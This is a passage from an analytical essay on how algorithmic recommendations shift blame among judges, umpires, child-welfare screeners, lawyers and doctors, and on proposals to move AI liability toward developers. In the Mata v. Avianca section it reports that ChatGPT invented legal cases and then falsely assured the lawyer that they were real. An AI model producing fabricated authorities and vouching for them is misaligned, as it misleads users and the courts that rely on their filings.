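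Albright also looked at defendants who faced only a misdemeanour charge and had a score of zero. Judges could easily see that these defendants were low risk, so they can't have learned much from the recommendation. The defendants' chance of avoiding money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

### Whether the recommendation protects the judge

The study shows that recommendations changed judges' decisions, but it did not measure how much blame judges expected or received. Albright infers from the pattern of decisions that the recommendations protected judges from blame. In the paper, "liability" means damage to a judge's reputation rather than a duty to pay compensation, which American judges rarely face over their rulings.

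The direct evidence is anecdotal. Albright cites a report that judges in New York City, after the state's bail reforms, routinely told the courtroom that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. Conversely, a Milwaukee prosecutor faced calls for removal after a man released on low bail went on to kill, and critics objected partly because the bail had not matched the risk assessment. Albright also cites a school therapist who found it hard to imagine releasing someone a similar tool had rated high risk.

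These stories make the explanation plausible, but judges may also have followed the recommendation because they respected the legislature or agreed with its aims. A law that recommends release adds no information about the defendant, but it does show how many people the state wants in jail. A judge who takes that as guidance would become more lenient even without fearing blame.

Any protection the recommendation offered was limited. A 15-point increase from a base of 31% gives 46%, so judges still departed from the recommendation in about half of the cases it covered.

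### Judges before an election

If judges follow algorithms partly to avoid blame, they should follow a recommendation to detain more often when a bad release would hurt them more. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) tested this with judges who had to win competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, the judges became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards.

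The data cover 38,953 bail hearings before 55 judges between November 2016 and July 2019. Angelova and colleagues compared the 17 judges who faced re-election in 2017 with the other 38. The algorithm recommended detention for a fifth of defendants, but judges released about two-thirds of that group before trial, so they had plenty of room to follow its recommendations more often.

This looks like defensive compliance, since an election gives a judge no new information about the defendant. Unlike the Kentucky study, this one includes a change in judges' exposure to blame while the recommendations continue as before. However, a judge seeking re-election might have been tougher on high-risk defendants even without an algorithm. The study can't rule this out because it has no group of judges who decided without one.

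More defendants waited for trial in jail, but missed court dates and new arrests did not noticeably fall. That is a little surprising, because the same three economists had found, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, that 90% of judges do worse than the algorithm when they override it. Fewer overrides should have improved decisions. Angelova and colleagues conclude that public scrutiny of this kind does not lead judges to use algorithms more effectively.

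### Umpires whom a computer can overrule

Tennis umpires decide whether a ball landed in or out, and a camera system called Hawk-Eye can check their calls with an average error of 3.6 millimetres. From March 2006, players at some professional tournaments could challenge a call. When they did, a large screen showed Hawk-Eye's reconstruction, and the call was overturned if the reconstruction contradicted it. Players had two or three challenges per set and lost one only when they were wrong, so they rarely ran out.

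Hawk-Eye recorded matches for broadcasters before it was used to review umpires' calls, so Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2025), in *Human Responses to AI Oversight*, could count umpires' mistakes before and after review was introduced. They combined Hawk-Eye's record of every bounce with a log of challenges, which shows what the umpires originally called. Their data cover 698 men's singles matches, 109 without review and 589 with it, in which 16,812 balls landed within 100 millimetres of a line.

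Umpires got 13.9% of these close calls wrong before review was introduced. Afterwards the error rate fell by 1.4 percentage points, a statistically significant drop. After controlling for features of the point and the match, the drop was 1.1 points, or 8%, which could be due to chance.

The kind of mistake umpires made changed more clearly than the number. When a ball landed within 20 millimetres of the line, umpires called "in" 42.8% of the time before review was introduced and 49.0% afterwards. They made fewer mistakes on balls that were just in, but their mistake rate on balls that were just out rose by 8.5 percentage points, or about a third.

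This makes sense given how the rules correct each mistake. If an umpire wrongly calls a ball in and the player challenges successfully, the player wins the point, as they should have. If an umpire wrongly calls a ball out, play stops and the players can't resume the rally from the same position. The umpire must then decide whether to replay the point or award it to the challenger, and either choice may infuriate a player. Umpires can avoid that risk by calling doubtful balls in.

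Accuracy suffered most on close serves, as the separate results for serves and other shots show:

| Shot | Distance from the line | Mistakes before review | Change after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve | Under 20 mm | 31.9% | **+7.3 points** |
| Serve | 20 to 100 mm | 9.1% | −1.7 points |
| Other shots | Under 20 mm | 32.5% | −3.1 points (could be chance) |
| Other shots | 20 to 100 mm | 8.0% | −2.0 points |

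Almog and colleagues think that umpires could call ordinary shots more accurately by concentrating harder, since the ball may land anywhere and attention can lapse. On serves, everyone is already watching the service box, and the ball travels much faster. If umpires can't see any better, they can only change which call they favor when unsure, and trying to avoid the more embarrassing mistake led them to make more mistakes in total.

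### The price of an overruled call

The researchers also estimated how much umpires disliked being overruled. In their model, an umpire weighs the effort of watching more closely against the consequences of getting the call wrong. They used the matches without review to estimate how hard it was to judge a close ball. They then estimated how strong the dislike of being overruled had to be for the same umpires to behave as they did once review began.

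In the model, umpires cared 37% more about wrongly calling a ball out if Hawk-Eye overturned the call. Players challenged only about 45% of the balls that umpires wrongly called out, so the average mistake of this kind bothered umpires about 17% more. Their estimated concern about wrongly calling a ball in hardly changed.

Both figures depend on the model, which assumes that the two mistakes mattered equally to umpires before review and that judging the ball did not become harder or easier. Umpires don't seem to have been worried about their careers, because the tour did not use Hawk-Eye to assess them during these years. The researchers suspect that umpires wanted to avoid shame, embarrassment and the arguments that followed. Hawk-Eye had already shown mistakes to television viewers before 2006, so the estimate covers only the added effect of public correction on court.

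The umpires' shift toward calling more balls in took more than a year to develop fully, and officials had not told them to make it. It was clear only in the early rounds of tournaments, where the umpires tend to be less skilled. Almog and colleagues compare this with research by Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, who found that less skilled radiologists are more averse to missing pneumonia and so diagnose it more often in healthy patients.

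Players were still better off with review. Daniel Martin, one of the researchers, stresses in Kellogg Insight's *AI Has Entered the Court. Is This Changing Umpires' Calls?* (2024) that the study covered umpires' first calls, and that final decisions after review are "way better" than before.

### Screeners who feel pressure to agree

*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) reports the reasons that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave for their decisions, which the economists did not have from judges or umpires. The researchers watched staff at work and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors. Screeners take reports of suspected abuse or neglect and recommend whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides.

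A program gives each report a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities will later remove the child from home. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) explains that the county wrote guidelines strongly encouraging staff to investigate the reports with the highest scores. A supervisor who wants to close a case that scores 18 or more must follow an override procedure and explain why in writing.

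Several staff members felt they must not disagree with the score "too often". An analytics team discussed override rates at monthly meetings, and although nobody knew of an official limit, some staff thought they had exceeded an unspoken one. They sometimes went along with a high score against their own judgment. One said that "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool".

The score could also influence screeners more than they realised. One screener said it had never changed their recommendation. But while a researcher was watching, the same screener switched from closing a case to investigating it after seeing a high score, and said, "I have to recommend it." The score was not high enough to trigger the override procedure.

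But staff also faced pressure to open fewer investigations. Caseworkers, who investigate the reports but do not see the scores, complained about needless investigations, and one supervisor closed a case with a score of 13 partly to spare them the work. Staff also had good reasons to disagree with the program. They knew, for instance, that separated parents sometimes report each other repeatedly during a custody dispute, which raises the score without showing that the child is in danger.

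Thirteen people in one office are too few to show how common this pressure is, and it doesn't seem to operate everywhere. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but were unlikely to change a decision to match one. When their decisions differed from the score, they justified this by saying that the program relied too much on old records and didn't take context into account.

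### Information, anchoring, attention and effort

Apart from blame, new information is the most obvious possible reason why people in these studies changed their decisions. It explains little of the Kentucky result, because most judges already knew the risk level, and it doesn't explain why judges followed recommendations more before an election and then stopped.

Learning is harder to rule out in tennis. Umpires never saw Hawk-Eye's answer before making a call, but successful challenges could have taught them about their eyesight. Slightly more than half of the balls within 20 millimetres of the line were in, yet before review umpires called only 42.8% of them in. Almog and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people see a moving ball as having travelled further than it has, which would produce this bias. The rise to 49.0% was slow and brought umpires closer to the true share, both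 of which would fit learning. But learning alone should have made their close calls more accurate, and on serves they became less accurate.

Anchoring is the tendency to move towards a suggested answer, whether or not it is informative. It could explain much of the Kentucky result, since judges heard "no money bail" suggested in the cases where they became more lenient. Albright's data can't separate anchoring from protection against blame. The election data separate them better, because the suggestion was there all along and judges gave it more weight only when an election was near. Anchoring can't explain the umpire results, because umpires had no suggestion to anchor on.

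Greater attention is the best explanation for umpires' improvement on ordinary shots. It may also explain some of the benefits of algorithms in child protection. *Human Responses to AI Oversight* summarises a field experiment, *Better Together?* (2025), in which workers given a risk score made decisions that led to fewer children being hospitalised. Workers appeared to shift their attention to other features of the allegations, and the gain did not seem to come from obeying the score. But greater attention should reduce mistakes of both kinds, so it can't explain why umpires traded one kind for the other.

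People may also agree with a machine to save themselves work. Allegheny's staff found the override paperwork tedious, and one screener relied on the score more when in a hurry, so it is hard to tell whether staff there were saving effort or avoiding blame. In Kentucky an override took only a few words, though perhaps even that effort matters in a phone call that lasts a few minutes. Umpires had the most reason to relax, because Hawk-Eye would correct many of their mistakes, but overall they don't seem to have become more careless.

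The evidence for blame as the explanation is therefore strongest where the consequences of being blamed changed but the advice did not, as in the elections, or where there was no advice, as in tennis. The Kentucky study has the most careful measurement of the three but provides the least evidence about why the judges acted as they did.

### From courtrooms and tennis courts to hospitals

Like an umpire judging a close serve, a radiologist who can't see a faint patch any more clearly can still change how readily to call it suspicious. If a hospital investigated every missed cancer but ignored needless recalls, its radiologists would probably recall more healthy women, even if they got no better at finding tumours. An audit that counted both mistakes would be less likely to have this effect.

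The way software presents its results may matter too. A program can report a 12% risk of cancer or turn that figure into a recommendation to recall the patient. Kentucky's judges responded to a recommendation even when they already knew the risk. Albright applies the Kentucky finding to a healthcare algorithm that researchers had found to be racially biased. The company behind it replied that its recommendation was only one of many things doctors consider. HeartWise defended its screening program similarly, pointing out that the doctor makes the decision. The Kentucky result weakens that defence, because a recommendation can change many decisions even when the decision-maker is free to reject it.

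The effect is unlikely to be the same size for doctors. Kentucky's judges could point to a state law, which protects against blame much better than a company's software protects a doctor. Mock jurors were not clearly more lenient towards a radiologist when the AI had missed the same brain bleed. Judges also worry about voters and newspapers, whereas doctors face malpractice claims and professional discipline.

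Hawk-Eye is also a poor model for most medical AI. It is nearly always right, answers within seconds, and overrules the umpire instead of advising. A wrong call that a player challenges leads at most to a replayed point. An AI that reads scans makes many mistakes, and the truth about a patient may take months to emerge. If a radiologist leans towards the less embarrassing mistake, nothing like a challenge is likely to correct it before the patient is treated or sent home.

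The two kinds of mistake also differ in how visible they are. A judge who jails someone unnecessarily will almost never be proved wrong, which pushes judges towards detention unless something protects them when they are lenient. A needless biopsy usually comes to light because the tissue turns out to be healthy, but it seldom attracts as much anger as a missed cancer. Physicians therefore face some consequences for either mistake, and whether fear of blame makes them intervene more or less will depend on the specialty and on what the hospital chooses to review.

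## Lawyers sanctioned for citations that AI invented

Unlike a radiologist, who usually can't find out whether the AI is right before the report is due, a lawyer who asks an AI for supporting cases often can, because anyone can look up a citation in published court decisions. Judges have therefore had little sympathy for lawyers who file *hallucinations*, the usual word for false material that an AI presents as real.

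### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in 2022, alleging that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca asked a federal court to dismiss the claim, arguing that he had sued too late. One of Mata's lawyers, Steven Schwartz, wanted cases showing that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit. His firm's research service gave him little access to federal decisions, so he used ChatGPT, which he took for a kind of search engine. He asked it for arguments supporting his side, then for cases, and then for more cases.

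According to the judge's opinion in *Mata v. Avianca* (Castel, 2023), Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief and filed it on 1 March 2023. LoDuca had known Schwartz for more than 25 years and checked the text only for style. Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers told the court that they couldn't find most of the cases cited in the brief. LoDuca forwarded their reply to Schwartz without reading it.

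In April, Castel ordered LoDuca to produce the decisions. LoDuca got more time by falsely claiming to be on vacation, when Schwartz was the one away. He then swore to an affidavit that Schwartz had written, with excerpts from ChatGPT attached as if they were real opinions. One of these opinions began as a claim over a man's death and turned into a dispute about an overbooked flight. Schwartz had searched for that case and failed to find it, but didn't tell the court. He didn't admit using ChatGPT until 25 May, after Castel had raised the possibility of sanctions.

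Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 between them. They also had to send his order to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

The fine was for bad faith. Castel wrote that there is nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool, and careless research alone would not have been enough. A judge in that court who raises sanctions without a request from the other side must find bad faith, which includes suspecting the truth and avoiding confirmation of it. Schwartz met that test because he had good reason to think the cases didn't exist and kept quiet. Castel held that LoDuca acted in bad faith by signing without checking at all, though a poor check might have been merely unreasonable. He added that the record would look "quite different" if the two lawyers had come clean in March or April.

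The firm disagreed and, in a statement quoted in ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*, called the episode a good-faith mistake about what the technology could do. That excuse is plausible for the brief of 1 March, when few lawyers knew about hallucinations, but not for the affidavit eight weeks later.

### What a lawyer's signature certifies

Castel applied Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which long predates ChatGPT. Under the rule, a lawyer who presents a paper to the court certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, its legal contentions rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it. The duty continues after filing, so a lawyer who keeps defending the paper after learning it is wrong breaks the rule again.

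The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 of 2024 took the same approach, applying lawyers' existing duties, including competence, candour and supervision, to generative AI. Competence includes understanding a tool well enough to use it properly. Candour means not making false statements to the court, and correcting any already made. Supervision means taking responsibility for the work of junior lawyers and other staff. A 2026 appeals court ruling quoted in AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle* holds that competence and candour "apply no matter the tools attorneys used".

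English lawyers have similar duties. In June 2025 the High Court considered two cases together. In the judgment, *Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey*, Sharp (2025) wrote that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources before using it. The duty also applies when they rely on someone else's AI research, just as they are responsible for a trainee's work when they rely on it.

In the first case, a pupil barrister (a barrister in training) cited five non-existent cases while representing a man seeking emergency housing from his council. The reference number for one of them belonged to a real case about a charity's business rates. When the council's solicitor asked about the citations, she drafted a reply dismissing them as "cosmetic errors". A judge ordered her and the law centre that had hired her to pay £2,000 each.

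The lawyer denied using AI for her research. Sharp concluded that the lawyer had either deliberately included fake cases or used AI and untruthfully denied it. Either would be contempt of court, but the court referred the lawyer to her regulator instead of starting contempt proceedings.

In the second case, a solicitor relied on research that his client had done, partly with AI. Of the 45 citations put to the court, 18 were to cases that didn't exist. One fake decision carried the name of the judge hearing the application. The court accepted that the solicitor hadn't known, but referred him to his regulator too.

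### Real cases with false quotations

By 2026, judges were seeing more filings that cited real cases for things they don't contain. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), a federal appeals court listed 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements in one brief. The lawyer first blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and admitted using AI only when the court asked her directly. The court fined her $2,500. According to TheNigeriaLawyer, Judge Elrod wrote in the opinion that the court would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been honest. Elrod also wrote that not knowing the risk was no excuse.

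The same court had earlier considered making lawyers certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its output. It dropped the idea because the rules already required accurate filings.

False material of different kinds takes different amounts of work to catch:

| What is false | The check that catches it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The case doesn't exist | Look up the citation | The cases in *Mata* and *Ayinde* |
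| The case is real but the quotation isn't | Open the case and search for the words | The 16 quotations in *Fletcher* |
| The case is real but the brief misreports its result | Read the decision | *Fletcher*: the brief described a ruling that upheld sanctions as one that reversed them |
| The brief misstates what happened in the lawsuit | Compare it with the court file | *Fletcher*: the brief denied that the other side had served a formal motion |

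Invented testimony can be especially serious in criminal cases. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that the state's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony.

Courts hold government lawyers to the same standard as other lawyers. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a federal prosecutor filed an AI-drafted brief without verifying it. The court held him responsible for the authorities cited, "regardless of how they came to appear in the brief".

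Courts differ more over the punishment for false citations than over the duty to verify them. Two American appeals courts agreed on that duty within a week of each other but not on how harshly to enforce it, according to the law firm Kegler Brown. A New York judge ended a case because of a lawyer's false citations, then ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports. French courts had gone no further than warnings by March 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *The Risks of Hallucinations and Misuse of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

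### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains the best-known count of these cases. His database grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 in mid-December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States (Vaquill, 2026).

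Charlotin explains in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database mostly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. Many of those parties had no lawyer, so the total of 2,184 is not a count of sanctioned lawyers. When Elrod consulted the database in February 2026, it listed 239 American cases involving lawyers. The total also excludes false citations that nobody noticed, and it can't show what share of AI-assisted filings contain one. Still, it suggests that three years of fines and publicity have not stopped the problem. Sharp drew a similar conclusion about professional guidance, which English lawyers had plenty of before *Ayinde*.

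### Why Mata is not a moral crumple zone

The lawyers in *Mata* had all four kinds of control in the test drawn from Three Mile Island, Air France 447 and the Uber crash. They had information, because Avianca's lawyers had told them the cases were missing. They had time, with eight weeks between the brief and the affidavit. Schwartz had the skill, after about 30 years of litigation, and LoDuca had the authority not to sign. ChatGPT's developer contributed to the error, since the chatbot produced fake cases and then, when Schwartz asked, false confirmation that they were real. But asking the same program again was not an independent check, and Schwartz could have done one in minutes.

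A lawyer who fears blame can check the citations, which also helps the client. Doctors often have nothing similar to look up, so fear of blame can push them towards a choice that is worse for the patient. For lawyers, the main danger is that fear comes too late and leads to a cover-up, as it may have done in *Mata* and *Fletcher*.

### A junior lawyer with a deadline

Looking up a citation takes much less time than confirming what the case says. For a brief that cites 45 authorities, looking up each citation might take a minute, or 45 minutes in total. Reading enough of each case to confirm the quotation and the result might take 15 minutes, or more than 11 hours in total.

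Suppose the firm's AI tool drafted this brief, and a partner gives it to a junior lawyer at six in the evening to file by midnight. She has time to confirm that the cases exist but not to read them, and she can't move the deadline. She can still cut what she can't verify, or tell the partner which citations nobody has checked. If she warns the partner and he files the brief anyway, punishing her would hold her responsible for something she couldn't control. If she says nothing, she deserves some blame, but the partner deserves more for giving her an impossible task.

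The pupil barrister in *Ayinde* described something like this. She said that in her second six months she was extremely busy and nobody supervised her or checked her written work. Her chambers disputed this. Sharp gave little weight to the possibility that she lacked textbooks and subscriptions, because the barrister could have searched the National Archives' website. But the court decided not to pursue contempt, partly because she was inexperienced and partly because proceedings against her alone could not cover the people who had trained her and given her work. The court asked the regulator to look at them as well.

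A paralegal at the law centre came closer to taking the blame for other people's decisions. The email that dismissed the errors had gone out under her name, but internal emails and notes, which lawyers can normally keep confidential, later showed that the barrister had drafted it and the supervising solicitor had approved it. The paralegal had repeatedly asked for copies of the cases. Sharp found that she was "not at fault in any way", but she might have had trouble proving it without the internal records.

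### A supervisor who signs other people's work

Supervisors have more authority than juniors but often less information. A partner who signs several briefs a week can't read every case they cite. LoDuca is an easy example because he asked nothing, even though he knew Schwartz did not practise in federal court.

LoDuca's lawyers compared him to an associate in an earlier case, *Braun*, who was not sanctioned for signing a complaint containing a false statement. The associate had relied on the client's signed confirmation, a partner's messages and the firm's files, and had no reason to doubt them. Castel accepted that such a lawyer should not be sanctioned, but found that LoDuca was not in that position. On this reasoning, a supervisor would start to be blamed for more than they could control if they were sanctioned after asking who had checked the citations, receiving a convincing but false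 answer and seeing no warning sign.

The solicitor at the law centre falls in between. His small charity relied on specialist barristers and did not check their citations. Sharp referred him to his regulator over his weak response to the council's warning and over whether he had made sure the barrister was competent. English solicitors remain accountable for work that others do for them, whether or not they deserve blame for its errors.

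Under Rule 11, a firm shares liability for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, describes a court that spared a firm with an AI policy and more than 200 trained employees. The court ordered the lawyer, who chaired the firm's AI subcommittee, to pay $2,500 himself. The blame seems fair, because when told that his quotations were false, he had removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate account of the cases in place. But if a firm required checking and then set deadlines that made it impossible, sparing the firm would turn its junior lawyers into a moral crumple zone. Sharp warned that courts will now ask whether managing partners and heads of chambers have taken practical steps to prevent misuse.

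### A tool sold for legal research

Schwartz used a general chatbot, but the lawyer in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) used CoCounsel, an AI tool from Westlaw, a major legal database. The law firm Reed Smith reports in *What happens when artificial intelligence meets legal briefs* that he had a staff member upload court documents and generate first drafts of his briefs. The cases cited in the briefs were real, but some quotations were not, according to LMICK's *Sixth Circuit Signals Zero Tolerance for AI Hallucinations in Appellate Practice*. A promise that a tool cites only real cases therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate brief, even if the promise is true.

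The lawyer said he had never used CoCounsel this way for an appeal. The court removed him from the case and denied him payment for his work on it, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026). Social Science Space found specialist AI tools from both Westlaw and its rival LexisNexis among those named in incidents up to December 2025.

Lawyers who use a respected brand's tool have better reason to trust its output than Schwartz had, so the developer deserves a larger share of the blame. But Rule 11 lets a judge sanction lawyers, firms and the parties to a lawsuit, not the company that sold them the software. In that respect the lawyer is a liability sink, even when he deserves the sanction. The *Farris* lawyer still had considerable control, since he could have opened the cases and searched for the quotations.

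That would change if the check itself failed. Suppose a lawyer confirmed a quotation against what the vendor presented as the official text of a decision and filed the brief, but that text was AI-generated. He would have made a reasonable inquiry, and a sanction would punish him for the vendor's error. Subtler mistakes could raise the same problem. If an AI summarises a long decision plausibly but misses an exception, a competent lawyer might read the decision and miss the exception too.

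### Software engineers who can't look up the answer

Software engineers also have to answer for AI output, but they have no database where they can check whether a program is correct. For *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering*, Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026) interviewed 21 staff at a Danish software company with about 1,200 employees, a year after it began promoting AI. All ten software engineers expressed anxiety about being accountable for AI-assisted work, compared with three of the other 11 participants. One engineer worried about "not being able to fully vouch for the result". Another said that AI eased his workload but made him more anxious about doing something wrong.

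Alami and colleagues argue that the engineers had less control over how solutions came about but remained just as accountable. A moral crumple zone could form under these conditions, although the study doesn't describe anyone taking the blame for an actual failure. Engineers can read and test the code, but passing tests doesn't prove it will work in every situation. The volunteers all came from one company that builds software for public health and taxation, where mistakes matter a great deal, so engineers elsewhere may worry less.

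The company encouraged staff to move towards letting AI agents do whole tasks, but had not finished writing its rules on AI use. Some staff responded defensively. One tester refused to connect AI directly to other systems because he didn't want to be fired. A manager had heard colleagues say they did nothing because they didn't know what was allowed.

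## Proposals to move liability between professionals, employers and developers

Sanctions for false citations don't apply to the company that sold the AI, and patients find it easier to sue a doctor or hospital than a developer. Medical Economics (2026) reports that AI vendors routinely disclaim responsibility in their contracts, and that several American states have already made the physician's responsibility for AI recommendations explicit.

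Several proposals would move more of the cost to developers and hospitals. One American bill would do the opposite.

### Who could prevent the harm most cheaply

The main argument for moving liability comes from the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who proposed in 1970 that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to prevent the next one. The aim is to reduce harm at the lowest cost rather than to punish whoever deserves the most blame.

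Suppose a hospital uses a program that recommends drug doses, and three things go wrong:

- The model is faulty. It recommends doses that are too high for patients with weak kidneys, because its training data included few of them.
- The deployment is bad. The hospital has connected the program to a database that receives laboratory results a day late.
- The sign-off is careless. A physician approves a drug without noticing that the chart lists an allergy to it.

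Each error causes $1 million of harm a year. The table gives invented figures for what each party would have to spend to prevent it.

| Error | Developer | Hospital | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model | **$100,000** | $400,000 | $3 million |
| Bad deployment | $500,000 | **$50,000** | $2 million |
| Careless sign-off | $600,000 | $300,000 | **$20,000** |

If the physicians are liable for the faulty model, they can avoid $1 million of harm only by spending $3 million to recalculate every dose. It would be cheaper for them to pay the damages or stop using the program, and the model would stay faulty. If the developer is liable, it spends $100,000 on better data and the harm stops. By the same argument, the physicians should be liable for the careless sign-off, because they can read the chart at very little cost.

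This overlaps with the four questions about control, because a person without information, time, skill or authority can prevent an error only at great expense, if at all. But the party that can prevent an error most cheaply need not have done anything wrong. For example, a developer might have followed every accepted practice and still be the only party able to fix the model at a reasonable cost.

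In practice, courts don't have a table of costs to consult. The types of error also overlap, since a hospital may not know that late results matter unless the developer tells it. The distinction is still usable, and NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* makes a similar one between wrong model output, poor integration into clinical work, and clinicians' failure to follow correct output.

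### The American Medical Association's plan

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, uses a version of Calabresi's argument. Tanner reports that the AMA wants to hold accountable the party best placed to understand an AI tool's risks and to prevent or reduce harm.

The AMA published a framework based on this idea on 29 October 2026. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the framework gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. The AMA objects that physicians are expected to stand between the AI and the patient when much of its development and deployment is outside their control.

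Two weeks later the AMA adopted a position on legislation, described in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026). The AMA wants federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants any hospital, insurer or technology vendor that requires the use of a particular product to be responsible for the harmful errors that result. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. The AMA is lobbying for these proposals, but none of them is law.

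The rule about required use is the easiest to defend. A physician who can't refuse a program has lost some of the authority that would justify blaming him for its errors, and the hospital that took it away can also choose a better program. Deciding what counts as a requirement is harder, because a hospital might call its AI optional but schedule so many patients that nobody could finish the day without it.

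The words "as intended" could cause more trouble, because the developer writes the instructions. If they tell the physician to verify every output, a physician who misses an error has arguably not used the product as intended, and loses the protection when he needs it. If the instructions require no checking, the protection might cover a physician who approved a dose without looking at the chart. A legislature could avoid both results by protecting physicians who checked as carefully as a competent colleague would have. But those physicians already have a good defence to a negligence claim, so the law would mainly spare them the uncertainty and the trial.

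The framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, in which one party to a contract promises to cover the other's losses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). Suppose a court orders the developer to pay $700,000 of a $1 million award and the hospital to pay the rest. If the hospital has agreed to indemnify the developer, the hospital pays the whole million, even though the court put most of the cost on the party that could fix the model.

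Hospitals can also use such clauses in their own favour. NSO calls the current market a buyer's market and recommends bargaining for indemnification by the developer, adequate developer insurance, help with monitoring, and an agreement that the disclaimers in the terms of use won't apply. A large hospital group might get all of this, but a two-doctor practice probably won't, which is a reason to limit these clauses by law.

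The AMA has a stake in where liability falls. When federal regulators proposed in 2022 to make healthcare providers liable for discrimination by clinical algorithms, the AMA opposed that provision. The final rule requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce such discrimination. Other groups also want the burden placed elsewhere. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor the systems' performance, while AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, opposes monitoring duties that add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk.

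### The RISE Act

The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, or RISE Act, would protect the developer instead. Cynthia Lummis, a Republican senator from Wyoming, introduced it in June 2025. It had not left committee by the end of that year, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it.

The bill covers AI that "learned professionals", such as doctors and lawyers, use to serve their clients. To be immune from civil claims over the AI's errors, the developer would have to publish a model card, which describes how it trained and tested the system and where the system performs badly, and a model specification, which sets out the instructions that shape the system's behaviour. It would also have to give professionals clear documentation of known failures and suitable uses, and update it within 30 days of discovering a new failure. Immunity would not cover recklessness, deliberate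 misconduct or fraud, so a fraud claim like the one against HeartWise could still go ahead.

The case for the bill is that professionals are trained and licensed to judge their tools, but can do this properly only if developers disclose the tools' faults. A radiologist who knew that the software does unusually well on faint patches would have had more reason to look again at the mammogram. Developers have little incentive to publish their tools' failures when a plaintiff's lawyer may quote them in court, and immunity would remove that deterrent.

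But disclosure is often a poor substitute for repair. In the dosing example, the developer could keep its immunity by spending perhaps $10,000 to document that the program recommends too high a dose for patients with weak kidneys, instead of $100,000 to correct it. The warning might prevent some harm, since physicians could ignore the program for those patients, but it would prevent much less if the fault followed no pattern they could recognise. Hospitals could refuse to buy a program with an alarming model card, but only if a better one were available.

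The bill would also leave some patients with nobody to sue, since a physician who reasonably relies on a faulty program isn't negligent and the developer would be immune. Adding the AMA's protection for physicians would make this worse, because a patient injured by a faulty model would then have to show that the hospital had done something wrong.

### The European Union's product rules

The EU has gone furthest towards making developers liable. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Patients can use it against companies only through national law, so they may have to wait if their country is late in passing that law. Software that a hospital installed earlier generally stays under the 1985 rules.

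The new directive makes clear that software is a product, including AI and programs that run on a remote server. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect caused by an update, or by the lack of a safety update, while it still controls the software.

Patients will find it easier to prove their claims. A patient who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect, or the link between the defect and the injury, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient has shown that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

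A doctor's carelessness doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient. If a defective program missed a tumour and the radiologist negligently agreed with it, the patient can recover full damages from the manufacturer. The manufacturer can then seek a contribution from the hospital or radiologist under national law. This is nearly the reverse of the liability-sink argument, in which the clinician pays first and has to pursue the developer.

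The patient still has to prove that the program was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect. This could be difficult for a program that everyone knows is imperfect. If it detects 90% of cancers, as in the earlier mammogram example, it misses one in ten even when it works as described, so a single missed tumour is weak evidence of a defect. The patient would have a stronger case if the program missed far more than one in ten, or failed on a group of patients the manufacturer hadn't mentioned.

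The directive does little to address hospitals that deploy software badly or doctors who approve its output carelessly. A hospital that substantially modifies the software becomes liable as a manufacturer, but otherwise national negligence law applies to the hospital and its doctors.

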